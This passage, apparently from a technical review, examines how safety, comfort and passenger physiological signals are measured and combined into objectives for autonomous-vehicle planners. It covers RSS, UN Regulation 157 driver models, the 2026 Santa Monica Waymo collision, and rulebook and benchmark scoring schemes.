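Perception errors have a similar effect. If the front car is doing 18 m/s and the sensors measure 20, the safe distance in the original example is almost 5 metres longer than the software calculates. If the sensors miss the front car entirely, the software can't apply the rule to it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose using at least two independent sensing systems to detect every object. If each had a 1 in 30,000 chance of a dangerous error in any hour, and the errors were independent, both would fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. This would make testing feasible, but fog or low sun can affect several sensors at once, which would make joint failures more likely than this calculation suggests.

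RSS also measures responsibility, which is different from harm. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car approaching a crossing on green while a pedestrian waits at a red light. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car isn't responsible, even though the pedestrian may die. The car may therefore approach at normal speed "without worrying about the pedestrian". Koopman and Widen object to excusing crashes by pointing to other people's mistakes, and their objection applies here because an objective that contains only RSS wouldn't make the planner slow down.

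The best reply to the criticism about parameters is that every planner makes such assumptions. A planner trained on recorded driving also keeps a gap that is safe only if the car in front brakes no harder than some limit, but nobody can look up that limit. In RSS the limit is an explicit parameter, so a regulator can dispute it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, with different ones for wet or icy roads.

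IEEE 2846, a standard that the engineering association IEEE published in 2022, lists the assumptions about other road users that a developer's safety model must at least consider in common situations, such as how hard a vehicle ahead might brake, how fast a pedestrian might move and whether someone might be hidden from view. It applies to RSS and to other models. The standard does not set values for these assumptions, so two companies could both comply while one keeps a distance of 36 metres and the other 56. It helps an outsider find out why the distances differ, but someone still has to decide which one is acceptable.

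### The "competent and careful" driver in UN Regulation 157

Regulation 157 compares the automated system with a human driver. An approved system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", and an annex provides two computer models of a "competent and careful" driver as guidance on which collisions are preventable. A tester simulates a traffic situation with one of the models driving. If the model avoids a collision, the automated system should avoid it too.

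Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, describe both models. The simpler one, which they call CCDM, uses fixed thresholds. When a car in the next lane moves more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, the modelled driver starts to perceive a cut-in. The driver needs 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and 0.75 seconds to move to the brakes, then brakes only if TTC is below two seconds, taking 0.6 seconds to reach a deceleration of 7.6 m/s². If TTC is 1.5 seconds when the other car crosses the 0.375-metre threshold, braking begins with only 0.35 seconds left. The regulation gives no source for these values, though a Japanese industry document explains some of them.

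The other model, the Fuzzy Safety Model (FSM), estimates how serious a threat is and brakes in proportion, so the vehicle can slow gently before a situation becomes urgent, but neither model can steer.

Olleja and colleagues tested the models on near-crashes from SHRP2, a study that recorded more than 3,000 American volunteers in their own cars for up to three years. They used 38 events in which a slower car cut in and an undistracted driver avoided a crash by braking. They reconstructed both cars' movements from video and radar, then replaced the human driver with each model in turn.

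| Compared with the human driver | CCDM | FSM |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later, no crash | 24 | 10 |
| Braked later and crashed | 3 | 0 |
| Did not brake | 4 | 0 |

They conclude that the CCDM is less competent than it should be and that the FSM is probably too careful, perhaps because it reacts too readily to small sideways movements. The three crashes matter most for regulation because a tester who relied on the CCDM would classify them as unpreventable and excuse an automated car that had them, although ordinary drivers had avoided all three.

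The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because the human driver avoided a crash in every event in the sample. A model could only match that record or do worse, but it might avoid some of the crashes in a sample that included them. However, the selection doesn't explain why the CCDM braked later than the drivers in 27 of the 38 events. The FSM's early braking also doesn't prove that it is too careful, since these drivers had only just avoided a crash and a more careful driver might have braked sooner.

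The test result can also depend on how testers describe a traffic situation. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) ran driver models on situations from real recordings and on simplified versions that describe each one with a few numbers, as the regulation does. The effect of the simplification varied with the type of situation, the driver model and the pass criterion. A collision can therefore count as preventable in the recorded version but unpreventable in the simplified one.

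### Hidden pedestrians and the Santa Monica collision

All of these measures need another road user to measure from. Under RSS, a car must assume that any hidden spot may contain someone moving at any reasonable speed. If it also had to allow for unreasonable speeds, it could never leave a side road with a blocked view, because a fast enough vehicle might always be coming. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues let the speed limits for this assumption vary with the place, the right of way and other conditions. But they say an autonomous car may assume that a child behind a parked car will not step out.

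On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 am, a Waymo car without passengers hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, published preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). It reported that five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth and crossed quickly in front of it and behind a large SUV. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) where the limit was 25 mph, about 12 metres beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. The girl reported minor injuries.

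Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The company's crash report, as reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-13850* (2026), lists a single speed of 6 mph and omits the car's speed before braking.

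Under the 2017 version of RSS, the car could assume that nobody would step out from behind the SUV, so the hidden-pedestrian rule would not have required it to slow down at all. A stricter rule needs an assumed speed for the pedestrian. Let T be the time between a child coming into view and reaching the car's path. A car that is still far enough away can stop. A closer one has to be past the crossing point before the child gets there. Every position is covered if the car's stopping distance is no longer than the distance it travels in T seconds. With response time r and braking b, this gives:

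`v <= 2 * b * (T - r)`

Neither Waymo nor the NTSB has given the child's speed or the gap between the car and the queue. The table assumes a gap of 1.5 metres, a response time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 8 m/s²:

| Assumed speed of the hidden child | Time to reach the car's path | Highest speed allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 m/s (walking) | 1.07 s | 44 km/h (28 mph) |
| 2 m/s (jogging) | 0.75 s | 26 km/h (16 mph) |
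| 3 m/s (running) | 0.50 s | 12 km/h (7 mph) |
| 4 m/s (running fast) | 0.38 s | 4 km/h (3 mph) |

At 17 mph, the Waymo car would have met the rule if the rule assumed a walking child, narrowly failed it for a jogging child, and been far too fast for a running child. The rule is also lenient in that it ignores the car's length, so a child could still run into the side of a car that complies.

A car that obeyed the limit in the last row on every street with parked cars would be useless as transport, which explains why Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues made their exception. But the rule could vary its assumption by place, expecting a running child outside a school at drop-off time and nobody beside a fenced fast road. It could also tolerate a very slow impact. If it allowed contact at up to 10 km/h, the car's speed limit when a running child is assumed would rise from 12 to 17 km/h.

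Another estimate uses the published speeds and doesn't depend on the child's speed. A car braking at 8 m/s² needs only about half a metre to stop from 6 mph. If the girl had appeared at the same distance, the Waymo car would probably have stopped short of her from about 16 mph, and from 15 mph with some room to spare. The 15 mph limit that ended 12 metres earlier would therefore have been just low enough. The girl also came from the left and was hit near the right headlight, so she had crossed most of the car's width, and a slightly slower car might have missed her even without stopping.

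Waymo compares its car with a human driver from the moment the child becomes visible, with both travelling at the same initial speed. Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, objects that this leaves out any caution the driver should have shown beforehand. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), he notes that young drivers have quicker reflexes but older drivers have much better safety records, and argues that a careful driver would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off or taken another route. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution". Its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) lists other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby.

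Hitting the girl at 6 mph instead of 14 mph corresponds to braking roughly a quarter of a second sooner. This is a real benefit, and at a higher speed it could save a life. But a human driver with the slower reaction would also have stopped in time from about 13 mph. Driving at that speed instead of 17 mph adds four seconds over 100 metres past a school. Koopman's objection therefore holds if a careful driver would have been going that slowly, which Waymo's model does not test. In Waymo's favour, its car was already 8 mph below the limit, although it had turned out of a junction shortly before and may not have reached its intended speed.

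## Reading safety from the passenger's body

The measures described so far come from the car's motion or from what its sensors detect outside. Some researchers have instead looked for signs of danger in the people on board. When a car approaches a lorry too fast, a passenger's pupils widen and their skin starts to sweat, and software can record both without asking the passenger anything.

Engineers could use such signals live, with sensors in the car and a planner that drives more gently when the passenger becomes distressed. They can also record volunteers once and train a neural network to predict their reactions from the view of the road, so that passengers don't have to wear sensors. The network also works in an empty car, where live sensors have no one to measure, but it repeats any mistakes the volunteers made about what was dangerous.

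### What each signal reflects

Physiological arousal comes mainly from the sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for action by acting on the heart, sweat glands and blood vessels. People can't control it consciously.

| Signal | Usual change under stress | Sensor | Typical delay | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | Rises, but sometimes falls | Chest electrodes or wristband | A few seconds | Exertion, posture |
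| Heart rate variability | Falls | The same | Half a minute or more | Breathing, mental effort |
| Skin conductance | Rises | Electrodes on fingers, wrist or foot | 1–3 s | Heat, movement, nausea |
| Fingertip pulse amplitude | Falls | Light sensor on a finger | A few seconds | Cold hands, movement |
| Pupil size | Increases | Eye-tracking glasses or camera | Under 1 s | Light, mental effort |
| Brain activity | Voltage peak after a surprise | Electrodes on the scalp | 0.3–0.5 s | Eye and muscle movement |

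Heart rate variability is the variation in the time between heartbeats. If three successive intervals last 800, 850 and 810 milliseconds, the differences between neighbouring intervals are 50 and 40 milliseconds, and a common formula gives a variability of about 45 milliseconds. A reliable value takes many beats, so the measure is better suited to assessing a stretch of road than a single near miss.

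Sweat conducts electricity, so skin conductance, measured between two electrodes, rises when the sweat glands become active. Researchers separate the slow drift of this signal (the tonic part) from rises that last a few seconds (the phasic part). Van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues (2025), in *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*, consider it a promising measure of fear because only the sympathetic nervous system controls it. However, it responds to many things besides fear. A review by Bhide, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), *Defining, measuring, and modeling passenger's invehicle experience and acceptance of automated vehicles*, lists temperature, humidity and muscle contraction among the disturbances.

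Fingertip pulse amplitude is the size of the surge of blood that each heartbeat sends into the finger. It shrinks under stress because the body diverts blood from the extremities to the muscles and vital organs.

EEG, which records brain activity, responds fastest but is the hardest measure to take in a car. Van Elburg and colleagues note that electrical interference and uncomfortable electrode caps make its use there rare. It is still feasible in experiments, and *Physiological measurements in social acceptance of self driving technologies* combined it with eye tracking on 38 volunteers, who rode in the same car under human and automated control.

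Live signals from the passenger's body can help a car adjust its driving style during a trip, but most arrive too late for an emergency stop. *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 people in a simulator as other vehicles merged and braked hard. Over nine such events, pupil size changed a median of 0.4 seconds before perceived risk, which the researchers had reconstructed from ratings, while heart rate lagged by 2.5 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 35 metres in those 2.5 seconds. In the earlier example of an obstacle 20 metres ahead, the car had to start full braking within 0.57 seconds.

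### Experiments in automated cars and simulators

Beggiato, Hartwich and Krems (2018), in *Using Smartbands, Pupillometry and Body Motion to Detect Discomfort in Automated Driving*, put 40 people aged 25 to 84 in a simulator whose pedals and steering wheel did nothing. The simulated car, travelling at 100 km/h, approached a lorry travelling at 80 km/h. The car started braking 9 metres from the lorry and came within 4.2 metres of it. Each person experienced this six times, over two sessions about two months apart, and pressed a lever whenever they felt uncomfortable.

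They pressed it in 208 of the 240 approaches. Slowing by 20 km/h within that distance takes average braking of about 3.2 m/s², which is within nuPlan's comfort limit. The simulator didn't move, so the participants were reacting to how close the lorry was rather than to any force, and a limit on braking would have missed this.

During discomfort, passengers' pupils widened, their blinking slowed from 0.25 to 0.17 blinks per second, and they pushed themselves back into the seat. Heart rate variability fell, as expected. Skin conductance hardly changed, possibly because it was measured with a consumer wristband, and the wrist is less sensitive than the fingers. The readings also depended on how tightly people wore the band and where they put their hands. A thesis by Radhakrishnan found that the phasic part of skin conductance did follow drivers' ratings of discomfort during automated driving.

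Experiments in real cars give mixed results. In *Passenger Response to Driving Style in an Autonomous Vehicle*, Dillen (2019) varied an automated car's driving style while 20 people rode in it. Their bodies reacted more when a vehicle was close ahead, which also strengthened their reactions to acceleration and jerk. Stops produced stronger reactions than events without a stop. These physiological signals were associated with the passengers' own ratings, which supports using them, but the results suggest that a single acceleration limit cannot describe comfort in all traffic.

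Stapel, Gentner and Happee (2022), in *On-road trust and perceived risk in Level 2 automation*, sent 30 drivers around an 83 km route near Delft and Rotterdam, with and without assistance for steering and speed. They remained responsible for driving throughout. Their skin conductance rose most when time to collision fell below three seconds. It also rose during hard braking, as did heart rate and pupil size. But at least a quarter of the events of every type produced no skin conductance response.

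Stapel and colleagues then trained a network to detect risky events from ten seconds of skin conductance, heart rate and pupil size. It missed 36% of the moments when drivers had reported a risk and raised false alarms in 36% of the periods without events. A car that ran this check every ten seconds in uneventful traffic would produce about 130 false alarms an hour. The averages over many events were informative, but a planner has to respond to individual events.

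Van Elburg and colleagues tested whether a camera could do better. They replayed a real drive for 32 people in a moving simulator, in a calm and a more dynamic style, with and without a pedestrian crossing at a stop sign. Participants turned a knob to report their comfort. For the most uncomfortable version, software analysed the faces of 24 participants and found no reaction in 15. Eight of the other nine looked happy. Fear made up 0.19% of the emotion the software detected.

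They also trained a network to predict the comfort ratings. It was right, to within one to two points out of ten, 62.9% of the time with only the car's accelerations, 55.5% with only skin conductance and 65.1% with both. Adding skin conductance to the acceleration data a car already measures improved accuracy by about two percentage points. The comparison favours acceleration, however, because the same few recorded drives appeared in both the training and the test data. On unfamiliar roads, skin conductance might add more.

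### When heart rate falls

Heart rate fell from the start of the discomfort, although Beggiato and colleagues had expected it to rise as the car neared the lorry. It reached its lowest level about halfway through and stayed there until about five seconds after the discomfort ended. The same project's next simulator experiment, *Physiological correlates of discomfort in automated driving* (2019), also had 40 participants, and Bhide and colleagues report that heart rate fell again.

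A likely explanation is that the heart slows while a person watches and prepares to act. Researchers have seen this in golfers before a putt and in people waiting for a signal in reaction tests. Du, Yang and Zhou (2020), in *Psychophysiological responses to takeover requests in conditionally automated driving*, note that the heart is known to slow as a person takes in information and to speed up in a defensive response. In their simulator study, 102 participants had to take over from an automated car, and heavier traffic made a rise in heart rate more common. Heart rate also rose when the drivers on Dutch roads braked hard, but only after the braking had peaked.

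This fits the idea that heart rate falls in people who can only watch and rises in people who have to act, but these experiments differed in many other ways. Other studies found no clear effect. Bhide and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Karjanto and colleagues in which passengers felt more discomfort with an assertive driving style than with a gentle one, but their heart rates did not differ significantly. A study by He and colleagues found no reliable relationship between peaks in heart rate and perceived risk.

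Engineers therefore shouldn't treat a low heart rate as a sign of calm. An objective that rewarded a low heart rate would have favoured driving to within 4.2 metres of the lorry.

### Motion sickness

A passenger can feel sick in a car that is driving safely. *Motion Comfort Optimization for Autonomous Vehicles* (Aledhari, Rahouti and colleagues, 2023) describes a common theory that motion sickness arises when the movement people feel doesn't match what they see or expect. Drivers rarely get it because they know when they are about to turn or brake. Automation turns drivers into passengers, many of whom will be looking at a screen.

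Slow oscillation causes the most trouble. The international standard ISO 2631-1 gives the greatest weight to motion that repeats about every five or six seconds, and less than a quarter of that weight to motion that repeats every two seconds. It adds up the weighted acceleration over the trip to get a dose:

`dose = sqrt(sum(weighted_acceleration^2 * time_step))`

Among adults who aren't used to the motion, the percentage who will vomit is roughly a third of the dose. Doubling the acceleration doubles the dose, but doubling the length of the trip raises it by only 41%.

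Suppose a car following another in traffic keeps correcting its gap, so that its acceleration swings from 0.7 m/s² forwards to 0.7 m/s² backwards and back again every six seconds. Its speed varies by only about 5 km/h. Participants in the Dutch experiment by de Winkel and colleagues called peak accelerations in this range "good", and the peak jerk of 0.73 m/s³ is below even the strictest limit in the earlier table. After an hour the dose is 30, at which about 10% of passengers would vomit and more would feel ill. The exact figure is uncertain because it extrapolates the standard's formula from vertical motion, as on a ship, to a car's braking and acceleration.

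A three-second plan covers only half of one such swing, so the planner can't detect the oscillation from a single trajectory. It needs a record of how the car has moved over the past few minutes. Letting the gap to the car in front vary a little, within safe limits, would reduce the oscillation. Advance warning may also help. Aledhari and colleagues describe a seat cushion that vibrates before the car moves. Its developers tested it on 20 people and found that it reduced sickness.

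Sickness also makes skin conductance harder to interpret. Bhide and colleagues cite an experiment in which skin conductance rose as people became more nauseous. A car that classified nausea as fear might keep a larger distance from other traffic, which would not help a passenger who needed steadier driving.

### McDuff and Kapoor's maze

*Visceral Machines* (McDuff and Kapoor, 2018) was an early test of whether software could learn to drive more safely from people's stress. Four licensed drivers, two men and two women, each spent about 20 minutes steering a simulated car through a maze of walls and ramps to find the exit. A light sensor on one finger recorded their pulse while the computer saved their view 20 times a second. This produced about 100,000 images, each paired with a pulse amplitude from 0 to 1, where a lower value meant more stress. In one recording, the amplitude began to fall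 before the driver turned sharply to avoid an obstacle and hit a wall.

The researchers trained a network on the first three quarters of each recording to predict the amplitude from the image alone, then tested it on the rest. The typical error was between 0.10 and 0.19, much smaller than the error from random guessing. The network predicted the most stress when the car was close to a wall or turning in a tight space.

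They then used this prediction, in which a high value means calm, to train other software to steer by trial and error:

`reward = λ * task + (1 - λ) * predicted_calm`

The task reward was the car's speed, its distance from the start or 10 points for reaching a goal, depending on the experiment. A collision cost 10 points and ended the attempt. The weight λ determines how much the task counts compared with calm. The values in this table are invented to show its effect:

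| Behaviour | Task | Calm | Reward, λ = 0.9 | Reward, λ = 0.25 | Reward, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, close to a wall | 1.0 | 0.2 | **0.92** | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Moderate speed, mid-corridor | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.53 | **0.73** | 0.77 |
| Parked in an open space | 0 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.68 | **0.81** |

The experiment showed the same pattern. On average over ten training runs, software with a middle value such as λ = 0.25 learned fastest and did better than software that received only the task reward (λ = 1) or only the calm reward (λ = 0). With very low values of λ, the car avoided collisions by barely moving.

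McDuff and Kapoor also tried starting with the calm reward alone and reducing its share to 1/N on attempt N, so that it made up less than 2% of the reward by attempt 95. The car went longer without a collision than with a constant λ of 0.25, apparently because it learned not to crash before it learned to go fast.

To check whether the network had simply learned to estimate the distance to the wall, the researchers replaced its prediction with 1 − e^(−d), where d is that distance. The car trained on the predicted pulse earned more task reward and drove longer without a collision than the car trained on this formula. They think the network had learned more about the situation, such as the danger of turning fast in a confined space. But the formula is a weak baseline because it ignores speed, and they didn't compare the pulse with time to collision.

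The participants were driving, so their pulse may have reflected the effort of steering as well as fear, and passengers might have reacted differently. The published driving results also rely on a network trained on one person, a 31-year-old man who found the task very stressful. His network was the least accurate of the four, although McDuff and Kapoor say the others gave similar results. Even such a rough prediction helped, which is encouraging. But the only obstacles were parts of the maze, so the experiment can't show whether this method protects people outside the car.

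### From pulse to brain activity and sleep

In *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to simulated traffic. They recruited 32 people but excluded 12 who got sick from the virtual-reality headset or weren't engaged enough in the task. The other 20 followed a car that braked without warning while 64 electrodes recorded their brain activity. The researchers looked for the P3, a voltage peak that appears 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after a surprising event. A neural network learned to predict from images of the scene whether the P3 would be strong. It was right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

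The driving software lost up to one point at each step when the network predicted a strong response, and 100 points for a collision. It also lost a point at each step when it was nearly stationary, to discourage parking. On a scale from 0 to 100 that combines distance covered and collisions, the software scored 79 when following a car that braked suddenly, compared with 16 for standard reinforcement learning. Software trained on human preferences between pairs of video clips scored 66, but the results varied so much between training runs that the difference between it and the brain-based version may be due to chance. In left turns across traffic, the brain-based version scored 57, standard reinforcement learning 45 and the preference-trained software 49.

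These results are better than those obtainable from a maze, but the network works only for the type of situation it was trained on. The P3 was also much stronger when participants braked themselves than when a computer braked for them. It therefore partly measures the work of responding, and may be weaker in a passenger in the same situation.

Chen, Guo and Li (2025), in *Towards Infant Sleep-Optimized Driving*, designed a system that uses a wristband to detect a baby's movements in real time. At regular checkpoints, perhaps one per kilometre, the software sets how assertively the car drives until the next. It earns up to one point per checkpoint for staying on schedule. If the baby wakes, the training run ends and the software can earn no more points. In simulation, this improved sleep while keeping travel times reasonable. The objective rewards gentle driving, but it does not detect danger,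 because a baby can stay asleep when the car is at risk.

### When fear and danger differ

Perceived safety is how safe people feel, while actual safety depends on how likely they are to be hurt and how badly. The two often agree. In van Elburg and colleagues' experiment, the pedestrian made no significant difference to comfort in the calm driving style but doubled the loss of comfort in the dynamic one. The car braked the same way with and without the pedestrian, so an acceleration limit would not have distinguished the two drives, but the participants noticed that someone could get hurt when the pedestrian was there.

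Expectations can also create fear when the danger hasn't changed. The researchers falsely told participants before their last four drives that the car might hit the pedestrian. One participant then felt that the dynamic style had become more aggressive, and was surprised to learn that the drive was the same as before. A car that treated such reactions as evidence of danger would learn to avoid safe manoeuvres.

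It is more dangerous when people stay calm despite a hazard. On the Dutch roads, headways below 0.8 seconds (22 metres at 100 km/h) produced no measurable reaction in the body, and drivers reported a risk in only 3.2% of them. A car trained to treat this calm as a sign of safety might therefore learn to tailgate. When drivers had no assistance on quiet motorways, their headway fell below 0.8 seconds about 81 times an hour. Assistance reduced this to 11, which Stapel and colleagues describe as removing a hazard that drivers were less aware of.

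People may also get used to risk. In van Elburg and colleagues' experiment, only one of the nine people whose faces had reacted did so as strongly the second time. The comfort ratings stayed fairly consistent, however, and Beggiato and colleagues found little or no habituation even after two months, though their participants experienced only six close approaches. Someone who commutes in an automated car every day might relax much more. If the car shortened its gaps whenever the passenger relaxed, the gaps could shrink little by little without ever alarming anyone.

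Individual differences make it harder to set a common threshold. In *Human-Centered Non-Intrusive Driver State Modeling Using Personalized Physiological Signals*, Puertas-Ramirez, Fernandez-Matellan and colleagues (2026) used wristband data to classify how alert four drivers were on public roads. Networks trained on one person were right 92.68% of the time, but accuracy fell to 54% when the training data included several people. The higher figure is probably too optimistic, because the researchers cut the recordings into 30-second windows that started every three seconds, then divided them at random between training and testing. Many test windows were therefore almost identical to ones used in training. Even so, a robotaxi that carries a new passenger on every trip would have little time to learn what is normal for that person. It would also need a rule for what to do when one passenger is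 frightened and another is not.

Some passengers are asleep and can't react, and some cars, such as the Waymo car in the Santa Monica collision, have no passengers.

Measuring safety from passengers' bodies can detect danger to people outside the car only if passengers notice it. Passengers may react to a pedestrian in front of them, but a passenger reading a book won't notice a cyclist 25 centimetres from the rear door. The cyclist may be terrified, but the car has no sensor on the cyclist's body. In the Dutch study, drivers showed no measurable reaction to being near a motorcycle or to vehicles merging, though these events were too rare to rule out a reaction.

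Finally, an emergency stop that saves a pedestrian will frighten the passengers, so an objective that penalises their arousal also penalises the stop. This is less of a problem for McDuff and Kapoor and for Zhuang and colleagues, because both teams kept a large separate penalty for collisions instead of defining safety by the passenger's body alone.

### The case for using the signals

The best argument for these signals is that software can learn much more from them than from crashes. A pulse changes throughout the drive and may give a warning even when no crash follows. McDuff and Kapoor collected about 24,000 labelled images per driver from twenty minutes in the maze. Collecting preferences by hand is slower. For their comparison, Zhuang and colleagues had three people judge 2,000 pairs of clips, which took about ten hours.

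However, time to collision and clearance can also be calculated at every moment, without volunteers. Recordings of people are most useful when they reveal something these formulas leave out, such as the extra discomfort passengers feel when a pedestrian is crossing. Once engineers know about such an effect, they can often add it to a formula and test it directly.

Distress matters even when it has nothing to do with injury. A passenger who spends half an hour afraid of a crash has had a bad trip, however safe the car was. Beggiato and colleagues add that discomfort may lead people to take over from the automation unnecessarily, which can be dangerous. People who dislike riding in an automated car may also go back to driving themselves. These are good reasons to include distress in an objective, but as a measure separate from safety, so that a calm passenger doesn't count as evidence of a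 safe car.

Asking people how safe they feel is often easier than inferring it from their bodies. In one study, He and colleagues collected 141,628 ratings from 2,164 people who watched video clips of motorway driving, and trained a network to predict perceived risk from how the vehicles moved. Watching a video is less frightening than being in the car, but rating risk during a real drive is difficult. Only eight of Stapel and colleagues' 30 participants reported no trouble doing so, and half sometimes forgot to give a rating.

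### Consent and health data

A record of someone's pulse can reveal illness as well as fear. EU data protection law puts health data in a special category, which companies may use only on certain grounds, such as the person's explicit consent. The four drivers in Puertas-Ramirez and colleagues' study gave informed consent, which is harder to obtain in a taxi, where a passenger may bring a friend or a child. A wristband makes the measurement obvious, but McDuff and Kapoor note that the pulse can be measured without contact, so a cabin camera could record it without the passenger noticing. Passengers should be able to refuse and still get the same ride, and a car that uses the signal only to adjust its driving can delete it at the end of the trip. A company that trains its software on data from volunteers does not need to collect such data from passengers.

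## Combining the measures into one objective

A planner has to pick one trajectory, so an engineer who has chosen limits, distances and comfort measures still has to decide how to combine them. The decision matters most when comfort conflicts with avoiding a collision, and two cases show how the ways of combining them differ. In both, the car is travelling at 50 km/h and has no room to swerve. In the first, the earlier example, a pedestrian is 20 metres ahead. The car hits the pedestrian at 31 km/h if it brakes at 3 m/s², but stops in time if it brakes at 5 m/s². In the second, the pedestrian is only 10 metres ahead and a collision is unavoidable, but braking at 8 m/s² would lower the impact speed to 21 km/h, compared with more than 40 km/h at 3 m/s².

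### Weighted sums

The simplest method is to multiply each measure by a weight and add up the results:

`cost = w_collision * collision + w_comfort * discomfort + w_time * delay`

Abouelazm and colleagues found that most rewards for reinforcement learning are sums, many of them without any weights.

If the weight on collisions is large enough, the planner makes the hard stop in the first case. In the second case, its choice depends on the form of the collision term. A fixed penalty is the same for both impacts, so the comfort term determines the choice, and the planner brakes gently and hits at the higher speed. A penalty that grows with the square of the impact speed avoids this.

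When measures are added together, a high score on one can also offset a low score on another. One reward function that Knox and colleagues examined awarded up to 1 point per time step for speed and deducted 10 for a collision, so ten steps at 80 km/h offset the penalty for a crash.

Developers mostly set weights by trial and error. Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted them until they were satisfied with how the trained software drove. Weights chosen this way may suit only the simulator, learning algorithm and training time used during tuning.

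*Driving is a Game* (2025) describes a planner that assigns −1.5 to a collision and weights of 0.9 to progress and 0.15 to comfort. Removing whole terms affected its benchmark results, but changing the weights made little difference. That is reassuring for ordinary traffic, where the terms seldom conflict. But the results are averaged over many scenes, so they are little help in judging how the planner handles the rare moments when the terms do conflict.

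### Hard constraints with comfort inside them

Alternatively, the planner can discard every candidate that leads to a collision and use comfort and progress only to rank the rest. If a hard stop is the only candidate left, the planner chooses it, however much weight comfort has. If every candidate leads to a collision, none remain, so the engineer has to supply a fallback, such as the 8 m/s² emergency stop of Le Large and colleagues.

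A constraint also needs a threshold, because forecasts are uncertain and nearly every trajectory carries some risk. If the planner discards trajectories with a collision risk above 1%, it treats those at 0.9% and 0.001% as equally safe, and may then choose the riskier one because it is more comfortable.

### Priority orders

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe the method they used at the driverless-car company nuTonomy. A rulebook is a set of prioritized rules. Each rule is a formula that gives a trajectory a score of zero if it complies and a higher score the worse the violation. When the rules are fully ranked, the planner compares two trajectories on the most important rule first and moves down the list only to break ties.

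A car whose options are all bad still has to choose one, so this method does not classify any situation as impossible. Censi and colleagues therefore write rules that measure the size of a violation. For example, they measure injury by the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. When that rule has the highest priority, the planner brakes hard in both cases. In the second, braking reduces the energy of the impact to about a quarter.

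Engineers can leave some rules unranked. Suppose an obstacle partly blocks the lane, and the car can stop behind it, squeeze past within the lane, or cross the lane marking to leave more room. A rulebook might rank getting past the obstacle above both clearance and lane keeping, but not rank those two against each other. Stopping is then the worst choice, but the rulebook doesn't determine how to pass. If engineers rank clearance above lane keeping, the car crosses the marking to leave more room, which is what the cyclist needed in the earlier example of a 25-centimetre gap. Engineers can merge rules of equal rank into a weighted sum, so the method reduces the number of weights but doesn't always eliminate them.

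The main weakness of a strict order is that tiny differences at the top override everything below. If the top rule measures predicted collision risk, two trajectories will almost never tie exactly, so comfort and progress will rarely affect the choice, and staying parked will rank above any trip. Treating small risks as equal solves this, but someone has to decide what counts as small. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a learning system with four ranked goals that needed a hand-tuned threshold for each. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) ranks trajectories by the most important rule each one violates. Tiny differences between violations of the same rule then don't matter, but a trivial violation of an important rule still counts as worse than a severe violation of a less important one.

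The order of the rules can also be contentious. Censi and colleagues rank avoiding collisions that are the car's fault above avoiding collisions that others cause, so their car hits an obstacle in its own lane rather than swerve into an oncoming vehicle. Applied strictly, this ranking would also make the car choose a fatal crash that is someone else's fault over a scratch that is its own fault. Koopman and Widen object to excusing crashes by blaming others, and their objection fully applies to this ranking. Putting the injury rule above both fault rules would remove the problem.

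Software that improves a plan through small adjustments needs a single number to improve, so a strict ranking of rules is awkward to use. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) offers a way to convert a fully ranked rulebook into one adjustable formula.

### Multiplied scores

nuPlan multiplies some components and adds others. As Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, describe it, the score is:

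`score = no_collision * on_road * direction * making_progress * (5*ttc + 5*progress + 4*speed_limit + 2*comfort) / 16`

In the first case, the gentle stop ends in a collision and scores zero, while the hard stop loses at most an eighth for discomfort. Multiplication therefore protects the pedestrian without a huge weight on collisions. In the second case, both options score zero, so the score gives the planner no reason to brake. NAVSIM's score has the same structure and flaw.

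The objective needs the factor for making progress because a parked car gets full marks for time to collision, speed limit and comfort, which make up 11 of the 16 points inside the brackets. When Jaeger and colleagues used a similar sum as the reward for training driving software, its nuPlan score rose by about 2.5 points, partly because each nuPlan scene starts with the car already moving at the human driver's speed. The same reward gave worse results in CARLA, another simulator, because the software tended to learn not to drive.

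*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) uses a less severe version for training. It multiplies progress by factors for lane position, speed, time to collision and other qualities, each at least 0.1. The comfort factor is at least 0.5, so discomfort alone can at most halve the reward for progress.

Choosing the components still requires judgement, and the choice differs between benchmarks. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* that CARLA penalises running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting another vehicle, while nuPlan's score does not account for red lights.

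### Rewarding a way of driving

Because arrivals and crashes come only at the end of a drive, developers often award points during the drive for behaviour that usually goes with good driving, such as staying near the lane centre. This practice, called reward shaping, can speed up learning. It also changes the objective, so the software may learn to collect these points without driving well, which is the failure Goodhart's law describes.

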